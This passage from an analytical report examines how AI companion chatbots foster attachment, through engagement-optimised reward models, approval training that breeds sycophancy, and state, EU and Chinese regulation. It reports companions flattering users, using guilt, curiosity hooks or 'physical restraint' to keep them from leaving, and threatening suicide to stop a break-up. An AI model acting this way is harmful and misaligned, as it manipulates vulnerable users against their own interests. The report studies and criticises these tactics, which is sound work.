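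An effect on births would be even harder to detect. In the Gallup poll, 10% of young Americans had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend. If a tenth of them had no children because of the chatbot, but would otherwise have had as many as anyone else, births to that age group would fall by about 1%. Birth rates in many rich countries were falling long before these products existed, for reasons demographers still debate, so it would be very difficult to attribute a further 1% fall to chatbots from national figures. Researchers would need to follow the same people for years, recording their use of AI companions before they found partners or had children.

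## How business models and training strengthen the cues

A company can build a supernormal stimulus without meaning to. If it repeatedly tests several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one people use most, the chatbot can become warmer, needier or more flattering. Whether this happens depends on what the company measures, how it trains its models and how users react.

### What an hour of attention is worth

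Companion apps compete in a crowded market. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 337 active apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. Most offer free chat and charge for extras, which can include romantic or sexual content. Subscriptions bring in most of the revenue, according to *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025). The paper quotes an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use this way, and that advertising could raise the figure fivefold. At those rates, someone who chats for two hours a day brings in about $22 a year, or $110 with advertising.

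This average hides a difference between ways of charging. A subscriber on a flat fee pays the same for ten hours a month as for a hundred, but the hundred hours cost the company more in computing. The company mainly needs that subscriber to renew. A company that shows advertisements or sells extra messages, by contrast, earns money directly from longer use.

Rauh and colleagues followed a script through five popular apps built around simulated relationships, before and after paying for a subscription. They found dark patterns in all five, which they define as interfaces that steer people's choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not the designer intended it. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat, and Linky offered daily tasks and slot-machine games.

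Attachment can also make it harder to leave a companion app. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, argues that corporate control can turn emotional attachment into technical and economic dependence. For example, if a user can't move a character and its memories to another app, the company can raise the price, and the user must pay it or lose the character.

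### Selecting replies that keep people talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is Chai Research's unusually clear account of how it made a chatbot more engaging. The company, which runs the Chai app, started with GPT-J, a small open language model, and trained it on novels because ordinary conversations had made its replies bland. It then collected 50 million partial conversations from the app and labelled the chatbot's replies automatically. Under the simplest labelling rule, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back.

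Next, they trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict these labels, so nobody had to specify what made a reply engaging. At each turn the chatbot generated four replies, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one.

The researchers tried three versions of the reward model on new users for thirty days and compared them with the same chatbot without one.

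| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The percentages are relative, so if 10 in 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the last version would raise that to about 13. With more training data and larger reward models, the gain in conversation length reached 70%.

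Rewarding a chat model for replies that kept people talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, so a company that wants people to come back has some reason not to prolong every session. Companies may still choose to measure time. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), which compares chat models on live users, suggests that retention may not capture what matters and defines engagement as the average time spent per visiting user.

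The Chai experiment shows that selection works, but not which cues it strengthens. Irvine and colleagues did not report whether the selected replies were warmer or needier. They may just have been better written, especially since the 2023 model was weak by current standards. A one-second delay shortened conversations by about 3%, so some of what keeps people talking does not depend on social cues.

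### Training on approval

There is better evidence that training makes chatbots flatter people. Companies commonly have people compare replies, train a reward model to predict which ones they prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce more replies of that kind. The raters usually judge a reply soon after reading it. If someone describes a quarrel with a friend, a reply that takes their side may please them right away, but its effect on the friendship won't appear for weeks.

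*Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, by W. Bradley Knox and colleagues, cites research in which even carefully collected preferences from professional raters encouraged sycophancy. It also describes how OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too eager to please. OpenAI said the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" in ways the company did not intend. Training had accidentally strengthened a social cue, even though the model was a general assistant and not a companion app.

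A small preference can have a large effect if the company applies it repeatedly. In this made-up example, a model's replies vary in warmth, and warmth has a correlation of 0.3 with approval scores. The company generates replies in groups of four and keeps the best-scoring one from each group. The best of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean score, so the replies it keeps are warmer than average by

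0.3 × 1.03 ≈ 0.31 standard deviations.

Suppose the company then trains the model to write like the replies it kept, and the new replies vary as much as the old ones. Another round of selection would add another 0.31 standard deviations of warmth. After five rounds, the typical reply would be about 1.5 standard deviations warmer than the original average, or warmer than roughly 94% of the original replies. Chai's researchers had only selected among finished replies, but they planned to use new conversations to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn.

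### Where the comparison with animal signals fails

Animal breeders use almost the same calculation:

R = h² × S

S is how far the animals chosen as parents exceed the average, h² is the share of that advantage that their offspring inherit, and R is the resulting change in one generation. In the chatbot example, S is 0.31 and h² is 1, because the new model keeps the whole advantage.

Natural selection can exaggerate a signal in a similar way. If parent birds feed the loudest chick first, and well-fed chicks are more likely to survive and breed, begging calls can get louder over the generations without any chick intending it. Chatbots and chicks both vary, users and parent birds respond more to some variants, and those variants become more common.

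Loud begging by young animals uses energy and can attract predators, which limits how loud it becomes. A warm sentence costs a company no more to produce than a cold one, so chatbot warmth lacks this limit. Animal parents that waste food on exaggerated calls leave fewer young, so selection can make later generations harder to fool. People can't evolve a defence against chatbots within a few years, but they can get bored or delete the app.

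The biggest difference is that a company decides which signals reach the audience. Evolution can't examine a trait and reverse it, whereas OpenAI withdrew its update once it saw the problem. A company can also decide what to reward in the first place. Selection can explain how a chatbot became manipulative without anyone planning it, but keeping the chatbot as it is after seeing this in the data is the company's choice.

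### What companions say when users say goodbye

The best evidence about manipulative replies comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, 11% to 23% contained a farewell, and among the longest conversations more than half did. A farewell gives the chatbot a chance to reply before the user leaves.

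The researchers then audited six apps. For each one they ran 200 short conversations, with GPT-4o writing the user's messages. After four exchanges the "user" said goodbye, and two people classified the app's reply. They found six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss
- implying that the chatbot will suffer if the user goes
- pressing the user to answer a question
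- ignoring the farewell
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average for these five is 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, used none. It focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose.

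Chai's low rate is surprising because its researchers had openly trained a reward model to keep people talking. The app may have changed since 2023, but the result suggests that rewarding engagement doesn't always produce clingy replies to goodbyes. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the auditors picked popular characters at random, so some of the manipulation could come from what users write and choose, such as Character.AI's "possessive boyfriend" character. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from optimisation, developers' instructions or side effects of training.

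### Curiosity, anger and backlash

To see whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a scenario in which an imaginary app gave one of the manipulative replies or a plainer neutral one, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

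| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something to miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Chatbot will suffer | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The researchers report that manipulative replies increased the number of messages users sent after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The averages in the table imply a ratio of nearly 16. These ratios are large because almost nobody wrote anything after a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the most effective reply gained about three messages and 80 seconds.

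That reply was a hint that Jessie wanted to say "one more thing". It worked by raising curiosity. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, curiosity rose from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while expected enjoyment of continuing stayed at about 57. The effect was the same after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it did not depend on a bond.

Anger also explained some of the extra messages, but not the extra time. People wrote back to complain or to correct the chatbot, then left. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about 75% of participants repeated that they were leaving and 43% answered politely.

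These results fit the distinction between liking and wanting, since people stayed longer without expecting to enjoy it. They are weaker evidence for a supernormal stimulus, because the experiments had no human partner for comparison and most people would also ask a human stranger what the "one more thing" was. Ordinary curiosity and good manners may have kept people in the chat even if the chatbot's cue was no stronger than a person's.

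Neediness had the smallest effect, and guilt did not explain why participants stayed. De Freitas later argued that needy companions keep people engaged through the caregiving system, but these participants had only just started talking to Jessie. An established user might find it harder to leave.

Restraint and neediness provoked the strongest backlash, making people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. Agreement that the company deserved to be sued rose from 17 out of 100 to 37 for restraint and 31 for neediness. One participant in the Jessie experiment posted a screenshot on Reddit, where others called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive".

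Hinting that the user might miss something did not detectably worsen any of these measures. People rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but apparently they didn't mind much. A company that tracked both time spent and cancellations would tend to drop the clingy messages and keep the hint. This selection could make manipulation both milder and more effective.

### Companions that resist a break-up

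Ending a relationship is harder than leaving a conversation. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (September 2026), Chen and Hiniker reported on interviews with 16 young adults who had dated an AI, apparently the same people as in their study of how AI romances begin and end. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. The participants used products including Replika, Character.AI, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

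One woman's Character.AI boyfriend insulted her, told her what to wear and threatened suicide when she tried to leave. She has been afraid to try another AI relationship since. Another woman's companion sent her notifications asking why she was with a person instead of with him. When a man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it feared he would stop talking to it when his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it.

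One participant said that when she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would block her, and winning him back used up her free messages until she had to pay for more. Her account doesn't show that the company planned this. Researchers could look for evidence by checking whether quarrels become more common as users approach the limit on free messages.

Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's urge to build and look after relationships. They conclude that AI companions are designed to hold on to users. The interviews are good evidence of what the companions did, but they provide little evidence about how they were designed. Another user had written the chatbot boyfriend who threatened suicide, basing him on a mentally ill character in a book. The chatbot may have been playing the part faithfully,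 although the company could still have blocked the threat.

Other companions let people go more readily. When one woman told her Replika that she wanted to go out and talk to people, it agreed that this might be good for her but added that she would always have it. She later decided to delete the app, but its farewell made her reconsider.

### Tracing harm back to its causes

Possessive behaviour in chatbots could have several causes at once. Knox and colleagues draw a causal graph that links causes to traits of the companion, and those traits to harms. Their list of causes, which is the same for every trait, includes commercial incentives, training objectives such as engagement, jealous or needy characters in the training data, hurried product development and the lack of settled norms for relationships with AI. It also includes giving users what they want at the moment, which they compare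 to handing a cigarette to someone who is trying to stop smoking.

They work through four traits in detail.

| Trait | Some suggested causes | Some suggested harms |
|---|---|---|
| The relationship has no natural end | Software doesn't age; companies want to keep customers | Guilt about leaving; less control over one's time |
| The company may withdraw the product | Low revenue; dependence on the company's servers | Grief; money and effort spent trying to save the companion |
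| The companion seems anxious and jealous | Engagement targets; jealous characters in fiction | Less contact with friends and partners |
| The companion arouses protectiveness | Lifelike displays of fear or need; engagement targets | Distress; reluctance to switch off a dangerous system |

Each arrow in the graph is presented as a hypothesis. The graph is useful because different causes call for different remedies. If jealousy comes from fiction in the training data, a model should show it in role-play before any training on approval or engagement. If engagement targets cause it, jealousy should increase during engagement training. A company could test this by comparing its model before and after that training.

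They say that a companion harms someone if that person ends up worse off overall than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. For example, a companion that acts jealous harms its user if it leaves him isolated and a better-designed one would not have. Merely failing to help him doesn't count. Their list of harms includes deception and lost money, so it covers more than the stricter test for a supernormal stimulus, which considers only the benefit that the response evolved to secure.

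### The critique of commodified intimacy

Muldoon and Parke put more of the blame on the business model. They describe an "engagement-wellbeing paradox", in which a company sells relief from loneliness but earns more if its customers stay lonely enough to keep using the product. They adapt the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of cruel optimism, an attachment to something that promises happiness but stands in the way of it. In their version, "cruel companionship", the user becomes attached to a product that can't return the feeling and may put off looking for someone who can.

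They argue that this happens in three ways. The companion rewards people for sharing intimate thoughts, which makes them want to share more. The relationship is unequal, because only the user can be hurt and only the company can change the character or the price. Finally, easy companionship may leave people with less practice at companionship that takes more effort.

Muldoon and Parke give examples of how a company can turn attachment into sales. Some users received intimate-sounding voice messages that they had to pay to hear. A study of Replika reviews on Google's app store found about 800 reports of characters introducing unwanted sexual content and ignoring requests to stop. Muldoon and Parke also criticise the company for aiming advertisements at lonely men and people with childhood trauma.

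They add that companies often give companions stereotyped feminine traits, such as docility and endless patience, or offer ethnicity as an exotic option. On their account, the exaggerated cue has a cultural history. A user may respond to a patient, undemanding girlfriend partly because films, advertisements and voice assistants have long presented women that way, so the response may be at least partly learned.

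The paradox is plausible, but Muldoon and Parke do not measure whether companies profit from lasting loneliness. They acknowledge that a company also gains by offering something people value. The longer trials discussed earlier found that companion chatbots gave little lasting relief from loneliness, which fits their critique, but did not show that the apps keep people lonely.

### Bonds that nobody planned

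Engagement revenue may not be the main cause of people's bonds with AI. If it were, bonds should be most common with products built to maximise engagement. *My Boyfriend is AI* analysed 1,506 of the top posts on a Reddit forum and found that 36.7% mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. In 10.2% of posts the relationship had begun unintentionally, for example during work on a creative project, while 6.5% described a deliberate search for a companion.

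The study shows that people can fall in love with an AI that wasn't designed for romance. Its platform figures don't show that ChatGPT creates stronger bonds, because Replika users have their own forum. Most posts also gave no clear account of how the relationship began. A language model classified the posts, and its agreement with a second model was only moderate.

Users can strengthen the cues themselves. One forum member advised others to tell the chatbot when a reply felt "too sterile" and to praise it when the tone was right. Members also saved descriptions of a companion's style so they could restore it after an update. Each user is selecting for the replies they like best, and this does not depend on a company having a revenue target.

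Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that emotional support from AI often begins during a practical task, as when someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions being upset, gets a kind reply and says more. A good experience makes the person more likely to turn to AI next time, which they call path dependence.

Their main evidence is another result from the MIT and OpenAI trial. At the start and end of the four weeks, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

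| Assigned topic | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Anything they liked | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Impersonal | Little change | Little change |

The researchers assigned the topics at random, so this is fairly good evidence that talking about personal matters changed people's stated preferences. It doesn't show that they confided less in their friends. Participants may have discovered that ChatGPT was a better listener than they expected, which could explain the change without an exaggerated cue.

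Shi and colleagues still think business incentives make the problem worse, because companies that reward time spent and return visits encourage flattery. Muldoon and Parke leave general assistants out of their critique because they consider the incentives markedly different. Training on approval may explain what companions and general assistants have in common. A company that sells an assistant for office work can still reward the warmer of two replies during training. Kirk and colleagues found that general models became steadily more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025.

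### Reasons to avoid dependence

Companies also have commercial reasons to hold back, because very long sessions may be a poor sign of loyalty. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) analysed conversations with Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, and found that people who had very long sessions tended to have fewer sessions overall, while those who came back most often had shorter ones. This is only a correlation, and the long sessions may have come from curious people who were never going to return. But it agrees with Chai's finding that the replies that best prolong a conversation are not the ones that best bring people back.

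De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps have session lengths rivalling those of games but lose many users over time. This loss of users counts against the idea that the apps' cues are irresistible. It also gives companies conflicting incentives, because a company that is losing users may try harder to stop them leaving or may decide that pestering them is part of why they leave. Flourish is an example of an app that lets people say goodbye without manipulation, but it doesn't show that doing so is profitable.

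Users may resist weaker cues. A member of the Reddit forum, who had role-played a wedding with a ChatGPT companion, described shedding "real tears" because OpenAI did not want its chatbots to feign love. If one company makes its chatbot less affectionate, users like this may look for a more affectionate one elsewhere.

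## Laws that restrict what companion chatbots may do

A company that makes its chatbot less affectionate may lose users to a rival. A law can remove this problem by binding every company. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 American states in 2026. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve state laws on companion chatbots that had passed by September.

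StateScoop links the push for regulation to the deaths of teenagers. Adam Raine, a Californian, died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, formed an emotional relationship with a Character.AI chatbot before he took his own life. Legislators mainly wanted to prevent more such deaths, so some of their measures don't affect the strength of a chatbot's social cues.

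| What the law acts on | Evolved response it could weaken |
|---|---|
| Disclosure that the chatbot is a machine | Perhaps caregiving, if the user thinks it has feelings |
| Crisis protocols | None |
| Age limits | Mating, attachment and caregiving responses, but only in minors |
| Particular relational features | Depends on the feature |

### Reminders that the chatbot is a machine

All twelve state laws require companies to tell users clearly that they are talking to AI. Some require a notice only at the start, while others require repeated notices during long conversations. In Washington, companies must also prevent a chatbot from telling any user that it is human. Several other states require this only for minors.

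Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243), in October 2025. A company must tell users that its chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

Few minors are likely to see that reminder, because even a heavy user who did all the day's chatting in one sitting would often stop before it appeared.

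An earlier version of SB 243 might have done more. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Both rules targeted the urge to use a chatbot rather than the enjoyment of it. The final law includes neither rule. James Steyer of Common Sense Media called the law "basically a Nothing Burger" in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

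There is little evidence that reminding users a chatbot is AI weakens their attachment to it. Kirk and colleagues' participants and the grieving Soulmate users all knew they were talking to software, and many were still sad to lose it. Labelling a partner as AI reduced closeness in Kleinert's experiment, but a reminder can't have that effect on someone who already knows their partner is AI.

A reminder might weaken the caregiving response if it convinced users that the chatbot doesn't suffer when they leave. But telling users that the chatbot is not human is the wrong way to do this, because people can believe that a machine is conscious. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, that belief grew with the chatbot's friendliness. Repeated reminders could also make a lonely person feel lonelier if the chatbot is their only confidant.

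Researchers could test this by randomly assigning established users to reminders that the chatbot is AI, reminders to take a break, or no reminders. After a month, they would compare how long people in each group chatted and how sad they felt about losing the companion.

### Crisis protocols

All twelve laws require companies to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. Companies usually can't offer a chatbot in the state without one. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require further steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, and Oregon requires companies to draw on clinical best practice.

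These protocols don't change the chatbot's everyday warmth. A chatbot can't physically protect anyone, but the protocols partly make up for this by referring the user to someone who may be able to.

From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The figures should help researchers estimate how often people express suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, though they will also depend on how readily each company's system makes a referral.

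### Age limits

According to Senator Warner's office (2026), the federal GUARD Act would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and require companions to tell all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials. It would also make it a crime for companies to knowingly offer minors sexual companions. The ban would protect minors from every exaggerated cue, but it would also take away any benefit they get from companions.

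The GUARD Act is not law. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). In June the House passed its own package of online safety bills, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that a competing Senate measure was an obstacle to its enactment.

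In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In mid-November, senators still hoped to pass online safety legislation as part of the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

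California nearly adopted a narrower ban in 2025. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025) describes a bill that would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual interactions with a child. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but Connecticut has since adopted a similar test with a longer list of harmful interactions than other states have.

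### New York's twelve banned features

New York has gone further than most states in regulating the cues that encourage attachment to chatbots. Governor Kathy Hochul signed Senate bill *S. 9051--B* (2026) on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office of Senator Gonzalez, who introduced the bill, said it would cover many of the ways chatbots can stimulate emotional connections with minors.

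The act lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not provide to minors. The last column is an interpretation and not part of the act.

| Item | Banned feature | Response it might weaken |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Suggesting that it is human, alive or has human emotions | Caregiving |
| (b) | Stating or implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure | Attachment, mating |
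| (c) | Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals | Caregiving |
| (d) | Flattery or sycophancy | Attachment, mating |
| (e) | Raising the user's emotions without being asked | Attachment |
| (f) | Using health or personal information from a previous session or from more than 12 hours ago | Attachment, mating |
| (g) | Deceiving minors about being a machine without feelings | Caregiving |
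| (h) | Any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general names it in regulations | Depends on the feature |
| (i) | Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | None |
| (j) | Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional or adult help | None directly, but it protects human relationships |
| (k) | Putting engagement ahead of its safety guardrails | None directly |
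| (l) | Sexually explicit material | Mating |

The ban on flattery has the best experimental support. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, participants felt almost as well understood by the sycophantic chatbot as by the people in their lives. The limit on memory has less support, because giving the chatbot a memory changed little in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

The rule on emotional questions probably misses much of what makes people rely on a chatbot. In the same trial, emotional topics raised reliance more than friendliness did. Item (e) bars a chatbot from bringing up a child's feelings, but it can still answer a child who wants to talk about her parents' divorce every evening.

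None of the twelve items expressly bans discouraging a user from leaving. A chatbot that said it would be lonely if the user left would probably break the rules on emotions and emotional appeals. Hinting that it had one more thing to say, which was the most effective farewell tactic in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, might not break any of the twelve.

A company may offer these features only to users it has verified are 18 or over, and a user's own declaration of age doesn't count as verification. Everyone else, including adults who skip the check, gets the restricted version. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

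### California's audits and time limits

Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Senator Padilla's office, in *A Victory for Children*, called it the most comprehensive set of protections for children using chatbots in the United States. The final text requires a company to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and to take reasonable steps to reduce those risks (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

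An independent auditor must also check whether the company complies. The first audit is due by January 2029, or before the chatbot's public release if that is later, and further audits are due every two years. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably applies to most dedicated companion apps, so the early audits would mainly cover general assistants from large companies.

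California requires companies that admit children to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from doing 14 things. Several match items on New York's list, but California's list is more specific about relationships. It includes expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

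| | New York, S9051B | California, SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules begin | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Praise | No flattery or sycophancy | No excessive praise that is out of proportion |
| Leaving | No specific rule | No discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often |
| Memory | No personal information from earlier sessions | Off by default, with an exception for safety |
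| Time | No limit | One hour per session and two hours a day by default |
| Notifications | No specific rule | Off by default |
| Highest civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation |

Suppose a girl mentions her nut allergy to a chatbot at breakfast and asks it for a recipe 13 hours later. Under New York's memory rule, the chatbot apparently couldn't take the allergy into account unless she mentioned it again, but California's exception would allow it to.

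California's time limits restrict the chatbot's constant availability. They are crude because they treat an hour of algebra help the same as an hour of confiding, but a company can enforce them without judging which of the chatbot's replies are too warm. Only a parent can change the limits, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder, as the official summary published by CalMatters (2026) confirms. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it seems to take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the replacement rules. Unless another law protects them during those months, Californian children could have less protection than they have now.

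Either law might lead companies to exclude minors. New York's ban applies if a prohibited feature appears "at any point" in an interaction, and no company can guarantee that a language model will never flatter a user. A company that excludes minors needs only a reliable age check to comply. Some teenagers would then presumably look for apps from less scrupulous companies.

### Manipulation rules in Europe and China

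The European Union's AI Act protects adults as well as children. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

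The significant-harm test would exclude many of companion apps' tactics. A plea that keeps someone chatting for another 40 seconds may be manipulative, but its result is hard to call significant harm. A regulator would have a better case if it could show that months of such pleas had cut a user off from friends. The company could still argue that the chatbot's behaviour emerged from training and was not purposeful.

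In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to order Luka, the developer of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The order led Luka to remove erotic roleplay, which many users mourned. An action about data and children thus weakened a sexual cue for adults in other countries. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million for processing data without a legal basis and failing to check users' ages.

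In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules that addressed dependence more directly. The draft would forbid companies to design human-like services to replace social contact or induce dependence. It also proposed prompting users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Companies could not obstruct a user who wanted to leave, which would seem to rule out chatbots hinting that they have one more thing to say or making the user feel guilty for going.

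### Lawsuits and the federal inquiry

Setzer's mother sued Google and the maker of Character.AI in 2024. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot's design contributed to her son's death. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025.

Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults in breach of state consumer protection laws. Consumer law could suit this subject well because a state may be able to show that a company misled customers without proving that the chatbot caused a particular death.

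The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry in September 2025 into the risks that several companies' chatbots pose to children, The Answer Detroit reports. The commission asked, among other things, how the companies make money from engagement. The inquiry is a study, so it may end in a report without charges. It could still reveal whether companies deliberately reward clinginess in their chatbots, which outsiders can't tell from the chatbots' replies.

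### Speech, privacy and adult choice

The constitutional protection of free speech may limit such laws in the United States. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, and a rule about what a chatbot may tell a teenager could also be struck down. Defenders of the rules can reply that a chatbot's output isn't necessarily anyone's speech. In May 2025 the federal judge in the Setzer case declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, but higher courts have not settled the question.

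Rules about notifications and session length seem easier to defend than New York's ban on "personal opinions", because they apply whatever the chatbot says. The ban might stop a chatbot from telling a 16-year-old which of two novels it prefers. Civil liberties and privacy groups also call the GUARD Act's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

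Age checks put adults' privacy at risk by requiring them to prove that they aren't children. The risk is unusually serious here because a leak could link someone's identity to their use of an AI girlfriend. New York reduces this risk by requiring companies to delete the information immediately and to offer at least one method that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous. California relies first on an age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system or app store. A company there can also avoid checking ages by giving everyone the child protections.

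In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans are ineffective approaches borrowed from social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. But parental controls work only if parents use them, and children with inattentive parents may be among those most drawn to chatbots. California's strict defaults are a reasonable response to that problem.

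Adults may also object that their choice of companion is nobody else's business. The state laws mostly allow that choice, since an adult who passes New York's age check can still have a flattering, jealous or explicit companion. Rules that make leaving easier also preserve adult choice, because users who want to stay lose nothing. The objection is stronger against measures like Luka's removal of erotic roleplay, a feature adults had chosen and paid for.

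### Definitions that catch general assistants

New York's act covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language. It exempts customer service tools and research or technical assistants, but only if they can't respond on other topics. The act therefore covers ChatGPT even when a student uses it for chemistry.

In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier version of the bill would cover tutoring software, coding assistants and language-learning apps that pose none of the dangers of companions. The final wording could still cause problems for them. A homework tool that calls itself a student's tutor implies a professional relationship, and one that says "you sound frustrated" may be bringing up the student's emotions unprompted.

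Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum similarly says in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. In California, trade associations considered the duties in that state's bill too prescriptive, and one group thought the costs would fall disproportionately on startups, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119* analysis.

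A narrow definition would have a bigger drawback, because it could exempt the general assistants that most people use for company. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products.

Legislators could keep the definition broad but ban fewer behaviours. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) presents New York's bill as a ban on features that simulate companionship. A rule limited to those features would still allow most homework help. For example, a chatbot could tell a student that her proof is correct, but not that it missed her over the weekend.

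## Training and design changes that could weaken the effect

Even if legislators ban flattery, developers still have to build a model that doesn't flatter. Four changes to training or design could weaken the cues that bond people to chatbots, though some have much stronger evidence than others.

| Change | How a developer could make it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reward later outcomes | Judge a chatbot by users' ratings or wellbeing after weeks of use | A proposal, though a month-long trial shows how ratings change |
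| Limit relationship-seeking | Steer the model, or penalise replies that are too friendly | A randomised trial on people |
| Set boundaries and support human contact | Train the model on replies that experts prefer | Tests of models' replies, not of the effect on users |
| Remove distress at goodbyes | Train the model not to plead, or block pleading replies | Experiments on people in single conversations |

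### Socioaffective alignment

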